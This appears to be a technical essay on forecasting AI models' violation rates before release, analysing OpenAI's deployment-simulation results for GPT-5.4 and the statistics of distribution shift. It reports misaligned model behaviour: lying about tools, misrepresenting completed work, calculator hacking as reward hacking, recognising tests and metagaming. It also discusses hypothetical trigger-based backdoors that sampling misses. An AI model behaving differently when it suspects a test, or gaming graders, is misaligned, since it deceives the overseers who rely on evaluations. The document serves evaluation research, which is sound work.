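Suppose a user asks the email assistant to tidy her inbox. The current model archives 1,900 newsletters, and she replies, "Now do the rest." If the sample includes this second message, the prefix contains her first request, the current model's tool calls and its report. The candidate model writes only the next response. It might archive more mail, delete some or ask what she means, but the replay doesn't show how she would have replied.

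The forecast is therefore a rate per response on the old model's prefixes. If D(old) is the distribution of prefixes in the old model's traffic and D(new) is the distribution in the new model's traffic, then

forecast ≈ V of the new model over D(old)

outcome ≈ V of the new model over D(new)

where a trajectory is a single response and a violation is whatever the grader flags. The two distributions can differ because users change what they ask, but also because each prefix includes the old model's replies. A candidate that always asks before archiving would never face the example conversation in that form. Simulating several turns would let the candidate's own replies shape the conversation, but in preliminary experiments it didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

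The same random sample of prefixes works for every category of violation, so nobody has to write or select prompts for each one. The sample size limits how rare a violation the method can measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

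### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), all with versions that reason before answering. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they finalised the forecasts before looking at the production results, which covered the second and third weeks after release.

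The correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over the 60 combinations of category and release. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5×, and the largest errors were roughly ten times that.

Most of the correlation comes from differences between the categories. Fabricated facts, for example, were about 150 times as common in GPT-5.4's traffic as remarks about being in a test. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of 0.88 between the forecasts and the outcomes. Assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 gives 0.87, and the median error is also about 1.5× either way. The table shows eight of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 responses:

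| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1× | 1.0× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
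| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

Lying about tools was the method's best result. The rate tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of it.

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the assumption of no change, and the results did not support it (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count is if the forecast is right. If the true rate is r and the forecast is too low by a factor of k, the forecast scores worse than a perfect one by about

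r × (ln k − 1 + 1/k)

per response. For the same k, an error in a common category therefore costs more than one in a rare category. The 2.5× error for fabricated facts costs 0.00105, while the 21× error for calculator hacking costs 0.00073. Simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its losses in these two outweighed its large gain on lying about tools.

Simulation had a smaller error than the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in three of the other nine. This difference comes partly from how the categories were grouped, because the assumption of no change is wrong by at least 1.5× in all 11.

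Before release, a developer also can't know which rates will change, only where the forecast differs from the old model's rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecast differed by at least 1.5× in eight categories, and the rate then moved in the predicted direction in five. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the forecast was for a large fall, but the rate rose. Errors in this direction are more dangerous because they can reassure a developer when a problem is getting worse.

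### Up or down

Predicting whether a violation will become more or less common is easier than predicting its rate. In the nine categories of disallowed content that OpenAI's hard prompts cover, the violation rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of 7 of these changes, and simulation correctly predicted 12.

This test compares simulated rates for the old and new models, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. For example, the harassment forecasts were too low by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 for all three releases. If we instead forecast by multiplying the old model's production rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates, the errors shrink to a factor of 1.1 to 1.6. But this correction improves only about half of the 27 forecasts in these nine categories, so the bias isn't steady enough to remove this way.

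Three of the five cases that make up the gap between 12 and seven are the extremism cases in which the rate on hard prompts stayed at zero, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, simulation scores nine out of ten and the hard prompts score seven. When rates changed by less than 1.5×, simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the hard prompts in nine, which is little better than guessing.

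The forum post by Williams and colleagues gives 92% (12 of 13) as a result of the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the other nine are from the retrospective forecasts. Simulation was right in all four GPT-5.4 cases, which is encouraging but not much evidence.

### The registration history

Registering a forecast means depositing it with a third party before the outcome is known, so nobody can change it afterwards. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, more than six weeks after release. They kept the same categories, measurement window and statistical tests.

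The team revised the forecasts after the measurement window had closed on March 26, so the production data already existed. The team says none of its members looked at the outcomes until April 21. If so, the revised forecasts are a fair test of the improved method, but they were not made before release. OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered and doesn't mention the revision, though the paper explains it in detail.

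After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in the figures for comparison. One had made the estimates from the hard prompts less accurate than they should have been. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured simulation, and correcting them changed the results:

| Forecasts | Better than no change | p | Better than hard prompts | p |
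|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| April 20, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If neither method were better, each category's difference in score would be equally likely to favour either one. The test counts how many combinations of signs give simulation an average advantage at least as large as the one observed. With nine categories there are 512 combinations, and 24 qualify, so p is 24/512, or 0.047. Because the corrections came after the team had seen the outcomes, Williams and colleagues say this result should not be called confirmatory, even though it is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

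The copying error alone explains why the average score in the first comparison switched from favouring simulation to favouring the assumption of no change. An average over 20 categories is fragile when a few common ones dominate it. The team deserves credit for publishing all three versions. The March forecasts are the closest to what a developer would have had at release, and they didn't significantly beat either alternative.

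The paper says that its March 6 registration preceded the release. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated March 5, and the measurement window, which was meant to open seven days after release, opened on March 12. The registration therefore probably came a day after the release, which makes little difference because the window had not yet opened.

The system card includes forecasts for the 11 categories of disallowed content. For harassment, the forecast was that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's responses would comply with the policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 responses. The observed rate was 63 per 100,000. Observed rates were higher than forecast in ten of the 11 categories, although OpenAI had expected them to be lower because other safeguards also operate when the model is in use.

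The card's forecasts also predicted the direction of change less accurately, getting it right in four of the nine categories with hard prompts, compared with seven for the April forecasts. The card compares a simulated rate for GPT-5.4 with what appears to be a production rate for GPT-5.2, so biases in the simulation don't cancel. Some of the measurements may also have changed between the two documents, since the card puts GPT-5.2's rate for sexual content at about 60 per 100,000 and the paper puts it at 89.

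OpenAI used the card's estimates mainly to check for serious regressions and concluded that very significant increases were unlikely. The rates for hate and emotional reliance then more than doubled, but both stayed below 0.04% of responses.

### Calculator hacking

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which a model passes off calculations as web searches. The behaviour began with GPT-5.1, where it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the releases studied. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a high score in training without doing what the designers wanted. In GPT-5.2 its production rate was 11.0 per 100,000 responses. The rate was forecast to fall by 85% to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2.

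Chance can't explain the gap between the forecast and the observed rate. If the simulation used roughly 200,000 prefixes, the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three flagged responses. The 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, or 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. Even the upper end is an eighth of the observed rate.

The underestimate also makes new kinds of misbehaviour harder to find. The automated audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. If the behaviour had first appeared in GPT-5.4, however, the simulation would have contained only about three examples, fewer than the ten assumed by the audit's detection threshold. The same number of real responses would have contained about 70. An unrealistic simulation can therefore cause the audit to miss a new behaviour, and a larger sample only partly compensates.

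### Two sources of error

To find out what went wrong, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own traffic. This splits the error into two factors:

production rate/forecast = (production rate/simulated rate on new prefixes) × (simulated rate on new prefixes/forecast)

The first factor compares real and simulated responses to prefixes from the same traffic, so it measures how much the simulated environment differs from the real one. The second holds the model and environment fixed and measures the effect of using old prefixes. The factors can offset each other. If the simulated environment halves a rate and the old prefixes double it, the forecast equals the true rate despite both errors.

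With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. Calculator hacking had a total error of 21×, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the simulated responses with a different sampling pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT users. They say they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking is especially sensitive to such differences because it depends on a tool. If the candidate had browser access in only a tenth of the conversations where it would have it in deployment, the simulated rate would be about a tenth of the true one. Violations that consist only of text, such as insults, should be easier to reproduce because they need no tool.

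The environment caused the largest errors, which is encouraging for the method because a developer can improve software more easily than predict what users will do. A developer can also check the environment before release by having the old model respond to prefixes from its own past conversations and comparing the simulated violation rate with the known production rate. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 and its production rate was 56.0, so a developer could have seen from this check that the forecast for GPT-5.4 might also be too low. The check can't detect a mismatch that affects only the new model.

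The 2.5× limit on the error from old prefixes is less general because it comes from one model change within the same product. A release that gave users new tools could change the prefixes much more.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Agents are harder to replay because their context extends beyond the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run, and the results depend on files, network services and other things that have since changed. Recreating all of this exactly may be infeasible. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead would be unsafe because it could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

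Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model, the tool simulator, write the results that the tools would have returned. They gave it four aids:

- The original run. If the candidate makes the same call as the old model did, it can get the same result. This also reproduces temporary faults, such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.
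- The codebase as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run many of the candidate's commands there and return the true output.
- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other conversations, which shows what a typical result looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look things up without changing them.

The original run helps the simulator less as the candidate's actions diverge from it. If both models search the inbox for newsletters, the simulator can return the same 1,900 messages. If the candidate searches for large attachments instead, and the simulator has no copy of the mailbox, it has to invent the results. Those results must also be consistent with earlier actions, so that a message the candidate has deleted doesn't turn up in a later search.

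For the test, they used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was the candidate model, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tool responses. Another copy of GPT-5.4 acted as a discriminator, which received a prefix with one real and one simulated continuation and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about the rate expected from random guessing. Each aid they tested separately also helped.

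A score near 50% shows that this discriminator couldn't tell the runs apart, but a better one might. The team had improved both sides' prompts in turn over eight rounds, which makes the test stricter than a single attempt. Even if the simulated runs look realistic, the forecast violation rate can be wrong. Suppose one real run in 1,000 includes an unusual error message that provokes a violation, and the simulator never produces that message. The discriminator's score would barely change, but the forecast would miss all of those violations.

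Faults do seem to be a weak point of simulation without these aids. A reply below the forum post says that tool errors and other surprises can prompt a model to remark that it may be in a test. It suggests this is why such remarks are rarer in simulation without a tool simulator than in real use.

Comparing violation rates is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex traffic with simulated tools, the rates of misalignment were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. OpenAI forecast more misalignment for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 in most categories. The paper does not report the rates that followed GPT-5.5's internal release, so the agreement for GPT-5.4 is evidence that the simulated environment is realistic, but not yet that the forecasts are accurate.

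### Later use and outside comment

OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its system card for GPT-5.5 estimates rates of disallowed content from replayed traffic, and its card for GPT-5.6 has separate sections on forecasting misaligned behaviour from ChatGPT conversations and from internal traffic.

Outside comment has mostly concerned the results. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that, compared with the replayed figures for the older model, more responses claimed human experiences or were overconfident, while fewer passed off partial work as complete or made up tool results. He thinks these changes roughly cancel out. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% accuracy on direction and the limits on finding very rare failures. It leaves out the April revision and the failure to beat the assumption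 of no change, so it probably gives readers too favourable an impression.

OpenAI ran the published tests of forecast accuracy described here, using its own models, graders and traffic. Outsiders lack the production data to check a forecast, but another developer could repeat the whole study on its own traffic. Williams and colleagues encourage other labs to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour in use.

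## When deployment contexts differ from the sampled ones

An estimate of V applies to the distribution the tester drew contexts from. If users later bring a different mix of contexts, but tools and users react as they did before, q(c) stays the same for each context and only the context frequencies change. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. Below, D is the sampled distribution, D′ is the deployment distribution, and V′ is the violation probability over D′.

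### How far V can move

The *total variation distance* between D and D′ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of contexts. It is also half the sum of the differences for single contexts:

TV = ½ Σ |D′(c) − D(c)|

The violation probability changes by

V′ − V = Σ (D′(c) − D(c)) × q(c)

Since q(c) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when q(c) is 1 for contexts more likely under D′ than under D, and 0 for those less likely. The sum then equals the total variation distance (TV), so V can't rise or fall by more than that. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a version of this bound as the first result to relate a classifier's error rates on two distributions.

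In the email assistant example, if whole-inbox sessions grow from 5% to 15% of use and newsletter sessions shrink from 70% to 60%, the distance is 10%. V rises from 0.00112 to 0.00311, an increase of about 0.002, while the upper bound on the increase is 0.1.

The bound is nearly useless for rare violations. If V is 0.00001 and the distance is only 1%, V′ could be as high as 0.01001, about a thousand times V. The distance is also hard to measure. If every context contains the date, last month's contexts and this month's don't overlap, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows any value of V′. Testers therefore have to compare coarser features, such as language or type of task, and assume that the average risk within each group stays the same.

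It is more helpful to limit how much more likely any context can become in deployment. If no context becomes more than κ times as likely, each term in the sum for V grows by at most a factor of κ, so the violation probability in deployment, V′, is at most κV. For example, if V is 0.00001 and κ is 2, V′ is at most 0.00002.

V rises by the full factor of κ only if all the violations come from at most 1/κ of the contexts. In general, the worst possible V′ is the average of q(c) over the riskiest 1/κ of contexts. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) studies this quantity for prediction models, defining it as the worst average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. The two definitions agree when α = 1/κ. For the email assistant with κ = 10, half of the riskiest tenth of sessions are whole-inbox sessions and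 the other half involve old correspondence, so the average risk is about 1%. Any group of users who account for at least a tenth of sessions therefore has a violation probability of at most about 1%, however we define the group.

Estimating this average takes care because a tester observes violations, not q(c). If a test of 100,000 single runs finds ten violations, the worst 0.01% of runs are all violations, and their average is 100% whatever the true risks were. Li and colleagues avoid this by first predicting the risk from chosen attributes, such as a user's age or the length of a prompt, and then averaging the highest predictions. The resulting estimate covers only shifts in those attributes. Combinations of attributes also matter. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the error varied considerably across combinations of age and race, and checking each attribute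 separately would have partly hidden this variation.

### Reweighting old contexts

If the tester knows how the frequencies have changed, old test results remain usable. Each old run gets the weight w(c) = D′(c)/D(c), and

V′ = Σ D(c) × w(c) × q(c)

This is importance sampling for contexts, except that the tester can use only the contexts in the old sample. When whole-inbox sessions grow from 5% to 15% of all sessions, each one in the old sample gets a weight of 3, and each newsletter session gets a weight of 0.86. A test of 100,000 old sessions then estimates V′ with a relative standard error of about 10%, compared with 6% for 100,000 sessions drawn from the new mix.

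Precision falls quickly as the weights grow. *Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that weighting can reduce bias but greatly increase variance. If whole-inbox sessions had made up only 0.05% of the old sample, each would need a weight of 300. The 100,000 runs would include about 50 of them, with one violation on average, and the estimate would depend mostly on whether that violation occurred.

The weights may also be unknown. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes that the ratio is bounded or that the researcher knows it exactly. A developer might know the ratio for broad categories of use but is unlikely to know it for individual mailboxes.

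Reweighting can't correct for a context that D never produces, because D(c) is then zero. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states that every input that can occur in deployment must have at least some positive probability ε in the sampled distribution. The smaller ε is, the higher the variance, and if no such ε exists, plain reweighting doesn't work.

For example, let V be 0.00001 over the sampled contexts. After release, 1% of traffic becomes a new kind of context in which the violation probability is 0.01, while the other 99% keeps its old mix. Then

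V′ = 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

or about eleven times V. A service with a million sessions a day would go from 10 violations a day to 110, and the new 1% of traffic would cause 91% of them. No finite κ covers this change, since the new contexts had a probability of zero before, and the total variation bound allows anything up to a thousandfold rise. Testing another million old contexts wouldn't reveal the problem either.

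A developer who knows what the new kind of context is and has examples of it can test it separately. To keep V from doubling, the new contexts must add no more than 0.00001 to it, so if they make up 1% of traffic, their violation probability must be at most 0.001. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a violation are enough to show this with 95% confidence, compared with the 300,000 it took to show that V itself was at most 0.00001.

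### Users who respond to the policy

Some shifts have causes unrelated to the model. Williams and colleagues list world events, seasons, new third-party tools, and changes to privacy rules, which alter the set of conversations a developer may sample. A small beta test can bring the sampled contexts closer to those in deployment, but Jones and colleagues point out that it doesn't account for changes over time.

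Other shifts come from the policy itself, because people adjust their requests to what an assistant can do. The context distribution then depends on the policy π, and

V(π) = Σ D_π(c) × q_π(c)

Deployment Simulation, the replay method, combines the new policy's q with the old policy's D. Imagine that the email company halves the risk in whole-inbox sessions. Users notice that the assistant has improved and hand over the whole inbox more often:

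| Kind of session | Share with old policy | Share with new policy | q(c), old policy | q(c), new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletters | 70% | 55% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Old correspondence | 25% | 25% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Whole inbox | 5% | 20% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Replaying old sessions would show V falling from 0.00112 to 0.00062. In use, V would rise to 0.0021, nearly twice its original value, even though the new policy is at least as safe in every context. V can also fall without the assistant becoming any safer, if users who lose mail stop using it.

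An experiment with image generators suggests that such adaptation can be substantial. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image in at least ten attempts. They randomly assigned each person to the older DALL-E 2 or to one of two versions of the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target. The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, which is like replaying old conversations on a new model. This produced 51% of the improvement, and the other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the better model.

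The outcome was the similarity of two images, so the 49% does not directly measure violation rates, which adaptation could raise or lower. The participants also had a strong incentive to experiment, since the task paid $4 and the top fifth earned an $8 bonus. Still, they adapted within 25 minutes, without knowing which model they had.

Chat users seem to change their habits less. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examined the opening requests of about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users. Most users settled into a small set of phrasings within a handful of sessions, but began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Users chose when to switch, so we can't tell from the logs whether the new model caused the change. For some requests to small open models, ordinary rewording changed q(c) by several orders of magnitude, so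 if the new model did cause the change, V could shift even while people ask for the same things.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were fairly accurate even though the prefixes were old. But the production data came from the second and third weeks after release, so they would not include the effects of any slower adaptation.

A staged release measures the combined effect directly. If the email service has a million sessions a day and the company gives the new policy to a random 1% of users, it will see about 21 violations a day in 10,000 sessions. Five days are enough to estimate V to within about 10%, if the sessions are independent. However, these violations affect real users, which might be acceptable for misfiled newsletters but is clearly unacceptable for anything catastrophic.

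### Users who look for failures

V has little bearing on an attacker's chance of getting a violation, because it averages over contexts that the attacker would never choose. Most people who get a refusal give up or ask for something else, but an attacker rewords the request, tries again and keeps whatever works. The Alignment Research Center mentions adversarially chosen inputs as one kind of distribution shift. This kind is extreme, because a context with a one-in-a-billion chance of being sampled can become the only one an attacker uses.

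This is an argument for a worst-case measure, such as the highest q(c) over all possible contexts. It requires no guess about how people will use the model. It also suits harms for which a single success is enough, such as dangerous instructions that the user can pass on to others. Hilton gives a similar reason for studying tiny probabilities: they can grow a lot when the distribution shifts, so the concern is with worst-case rather than average behaviour.

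The usual reply is that nearly every model fails in some context, so the maximum is close to 1 for all of them and doesn't distinguish models that rarely violate from those that often do. In *History Anchors*, for instance, adding one sentence made all four flagship models choose unsafe actions. Testers also can't measure the maximum. A search gives only a lower bound on it, so a model may look good because the search was short.

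That seems a good reason not to score models by the maximum, but it doesn't justify scoring them by V, which gives almost no weight to attackers. Several measures lie between the two.

One option is to specify an attacker with a particular method and a budget of k attempts, and report the chance of at least one violation. Take two policies that each have some context in which they always fail. The attacker's method works in 1% of attempts on one and in 0.01% of attempts on the other:

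| Attempts | Method works 1% of the time | Method works 0.01% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 1 million | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The difference is obvious at 100 attempts but has vanished at a million, as it would for the maximum, so the number of attempts has to be realistic. That number depends partly on the developer, who can limit it by suspending accounts after repeated flags. The table's figures are also for independent attempts, whereas a skilled attacker learns from each failure. A low score against one method doesn't guarantee a low score against a better one. Jones and colleagues restricted their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt.

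Another option is to mix ordinary and adversarial contexts in stated proportions. If a share λ of sessions is adversarial, then

V = (1 − λ) × V(ordinary) + λ × V(adversarial)

If V(ordinary) is 0.00001, V(adversarial) is 0.1 and λ is 0.1%, then V is about 0.00011. Adversarial sessions account for 91% of the violations, though they are only one session in a thousand. A developer who is unsure of λ can report V for several values of it.

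But λ also depends on the policy, because attackers retry after a failure. Suppose 1,000 attackers each make up to 100 attempts and stop once they succeed. If each attempt works 10% of the time, they make about 10,000 attempts and nearly all of them succeed. If the developer cuts the rate to 1%, they make about 63,000 attempts and about 634 attackers succeed. The success rate per attempt falls by 90%, but the number of attackers who succeed falls by only about 37%. For harms of this kind, it makes more sense to count attackers than sessions.

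A third option is to average q(c) over the riskiest share α of contexts. At α = 1 this average equals V, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the highest q(c) in D. It requires no assumptions about attackers' methods, but it covers only contexts that occur in D, and an attacker may well write something that no ordinary user would.

### Policies that recognise tests

A policy can also behave differently in tests because it recognises that it is being tested. This is another shift in contexts, since test contexts contain cues that real ones lack, and the policy may respond to them.

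Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are to GPT-5.2. They collected its runs from production, replayed conversations and a range of traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished run and classified it as real use or a test. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for *metagaming*, meaning reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

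| Runs of GPT-5.2 | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
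| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.84% |

The classifier identified 98.9% to 100% of the traditional test runs. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". In production, the runs it mistook for tests mainly involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

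These percentages also give a lower limit on the total variation distance, which is at least as large as the difference in probability for any one set of runs. For the set of runs that the classifier labeled as tests, the probabilities under traditional tests and production differ by at least 93.5 percentage points. The bound on V′ therefore permits almost any violation rate in production, whatever the rate in the tests. The probabilities for replayed and real conversations differ by only 0.26 points, but the true distance between them could be much larger, because the classifier labeled runs as tests or non-tests and did not try to distinguish replays from originals.

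Even if a run is recognisable as a test, the model may not have behaved differently. The classifier was given the whole run and asked directly whether it was a test, but a model doing a task isn't asked that. In 8 of the 15 datasets of scheming tests, the classifier labelled virtually every run a test, yet the monitor found no run whose reasoning mentioned being tested. The 26.8% for scheming comes almost entirely from one dataset about sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs. A model that recognises a mathematics contest also has no obvious reason to answer differently. However, a cue can affect a model's behaviour even if the model's reasoning never mentions it.

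The monitors also rated how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in production. This is better evidence that behaviour changed, but it is one model's interpretation of another's reasoning. A direct measurement would run the same tasks with and without the cues that suggest a test and compare the violation rates. Those cues may make the model more careful, which makes the measured rate too low, or lead it to treat the task as a puzzle in which exploiting the scorer is fair, which makes the rate too high.

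If recognition does matter, its effect on the estimate depends on how often it happens in each setting. Let r be the share of runs in which the policy takes the context for a test. If recognised and unrecognised contexts are otherwise equally risky, then

violation rate = r × q(recognised) + (1 − r) × q(unrecognised)

Suppose q is 0.0001 when the policy recognises a test and 0.001 when it doesn't. A traditional test, with r at 99%, would give a rate of about 0.00011. In production, with r at 5.38%, the rate would be 0.00095, almost nine times as high. Replayed conversations, with r at 5.12%, would give almost the same rate as production. If r were 100%, the tester could not estimate q(unrecognised) from any number of runs.

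### A trigger absent from every sample

In the extreme case, a policy has q(c) = 1 in contexts that contain some trigger and q(c) = 0 everywhere else. If the trigger never occurs in the sampled contexts, every run is clean, and V over D is zero or very close to it, even though the worst-case q(c) is 1.

Hilton's imagined model, which behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032, is a policy of this kind. Any number of clean runs on today's contexts would correctly support a low V for those contexts. In 2032, every context would contain the trigger, and V′ would be 1 without any change to the policy. Reweighting the old sample can't help, because none of its contexts contain the trigger. Replaying real conversations could expose a trigger that is common in them, such as the absence of test cues, but not a future date.

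A tester could try to construct the missing contexts. Hilton says that changing the dates on newspaper articles probably wouldn't fool a capable model, because other details would reveal the forgery. The suggested remedy is to randomise whatever the tester can't know, such as the name of the president, so that a few of the documents are convincing by chance. If three details must all be right, and each guess has a 1-in-1,000 chance, about one document in a billion would set off the trigger. Plain sampling would almost certainly miss such a document, so the Alignment Research Center wants to apply low-probability estimation to a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible deployment context some probability.

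An audience member asked why the probability of a catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should be representative of the probability on a more adversarial one. Hilton answered that adversarial training has the same problem, because someone still has to come up with plausible situations, but was unsure how good an answer that was.

If real contexts in 2032 are up to a billion times as likely in deployment as under the wide distribution, κ is a billion. To guarantee that V′ stays below one in 1,000 using the ratio bound, the tester would have to show that the violation probability under the wide distribution is below one in a trillion.
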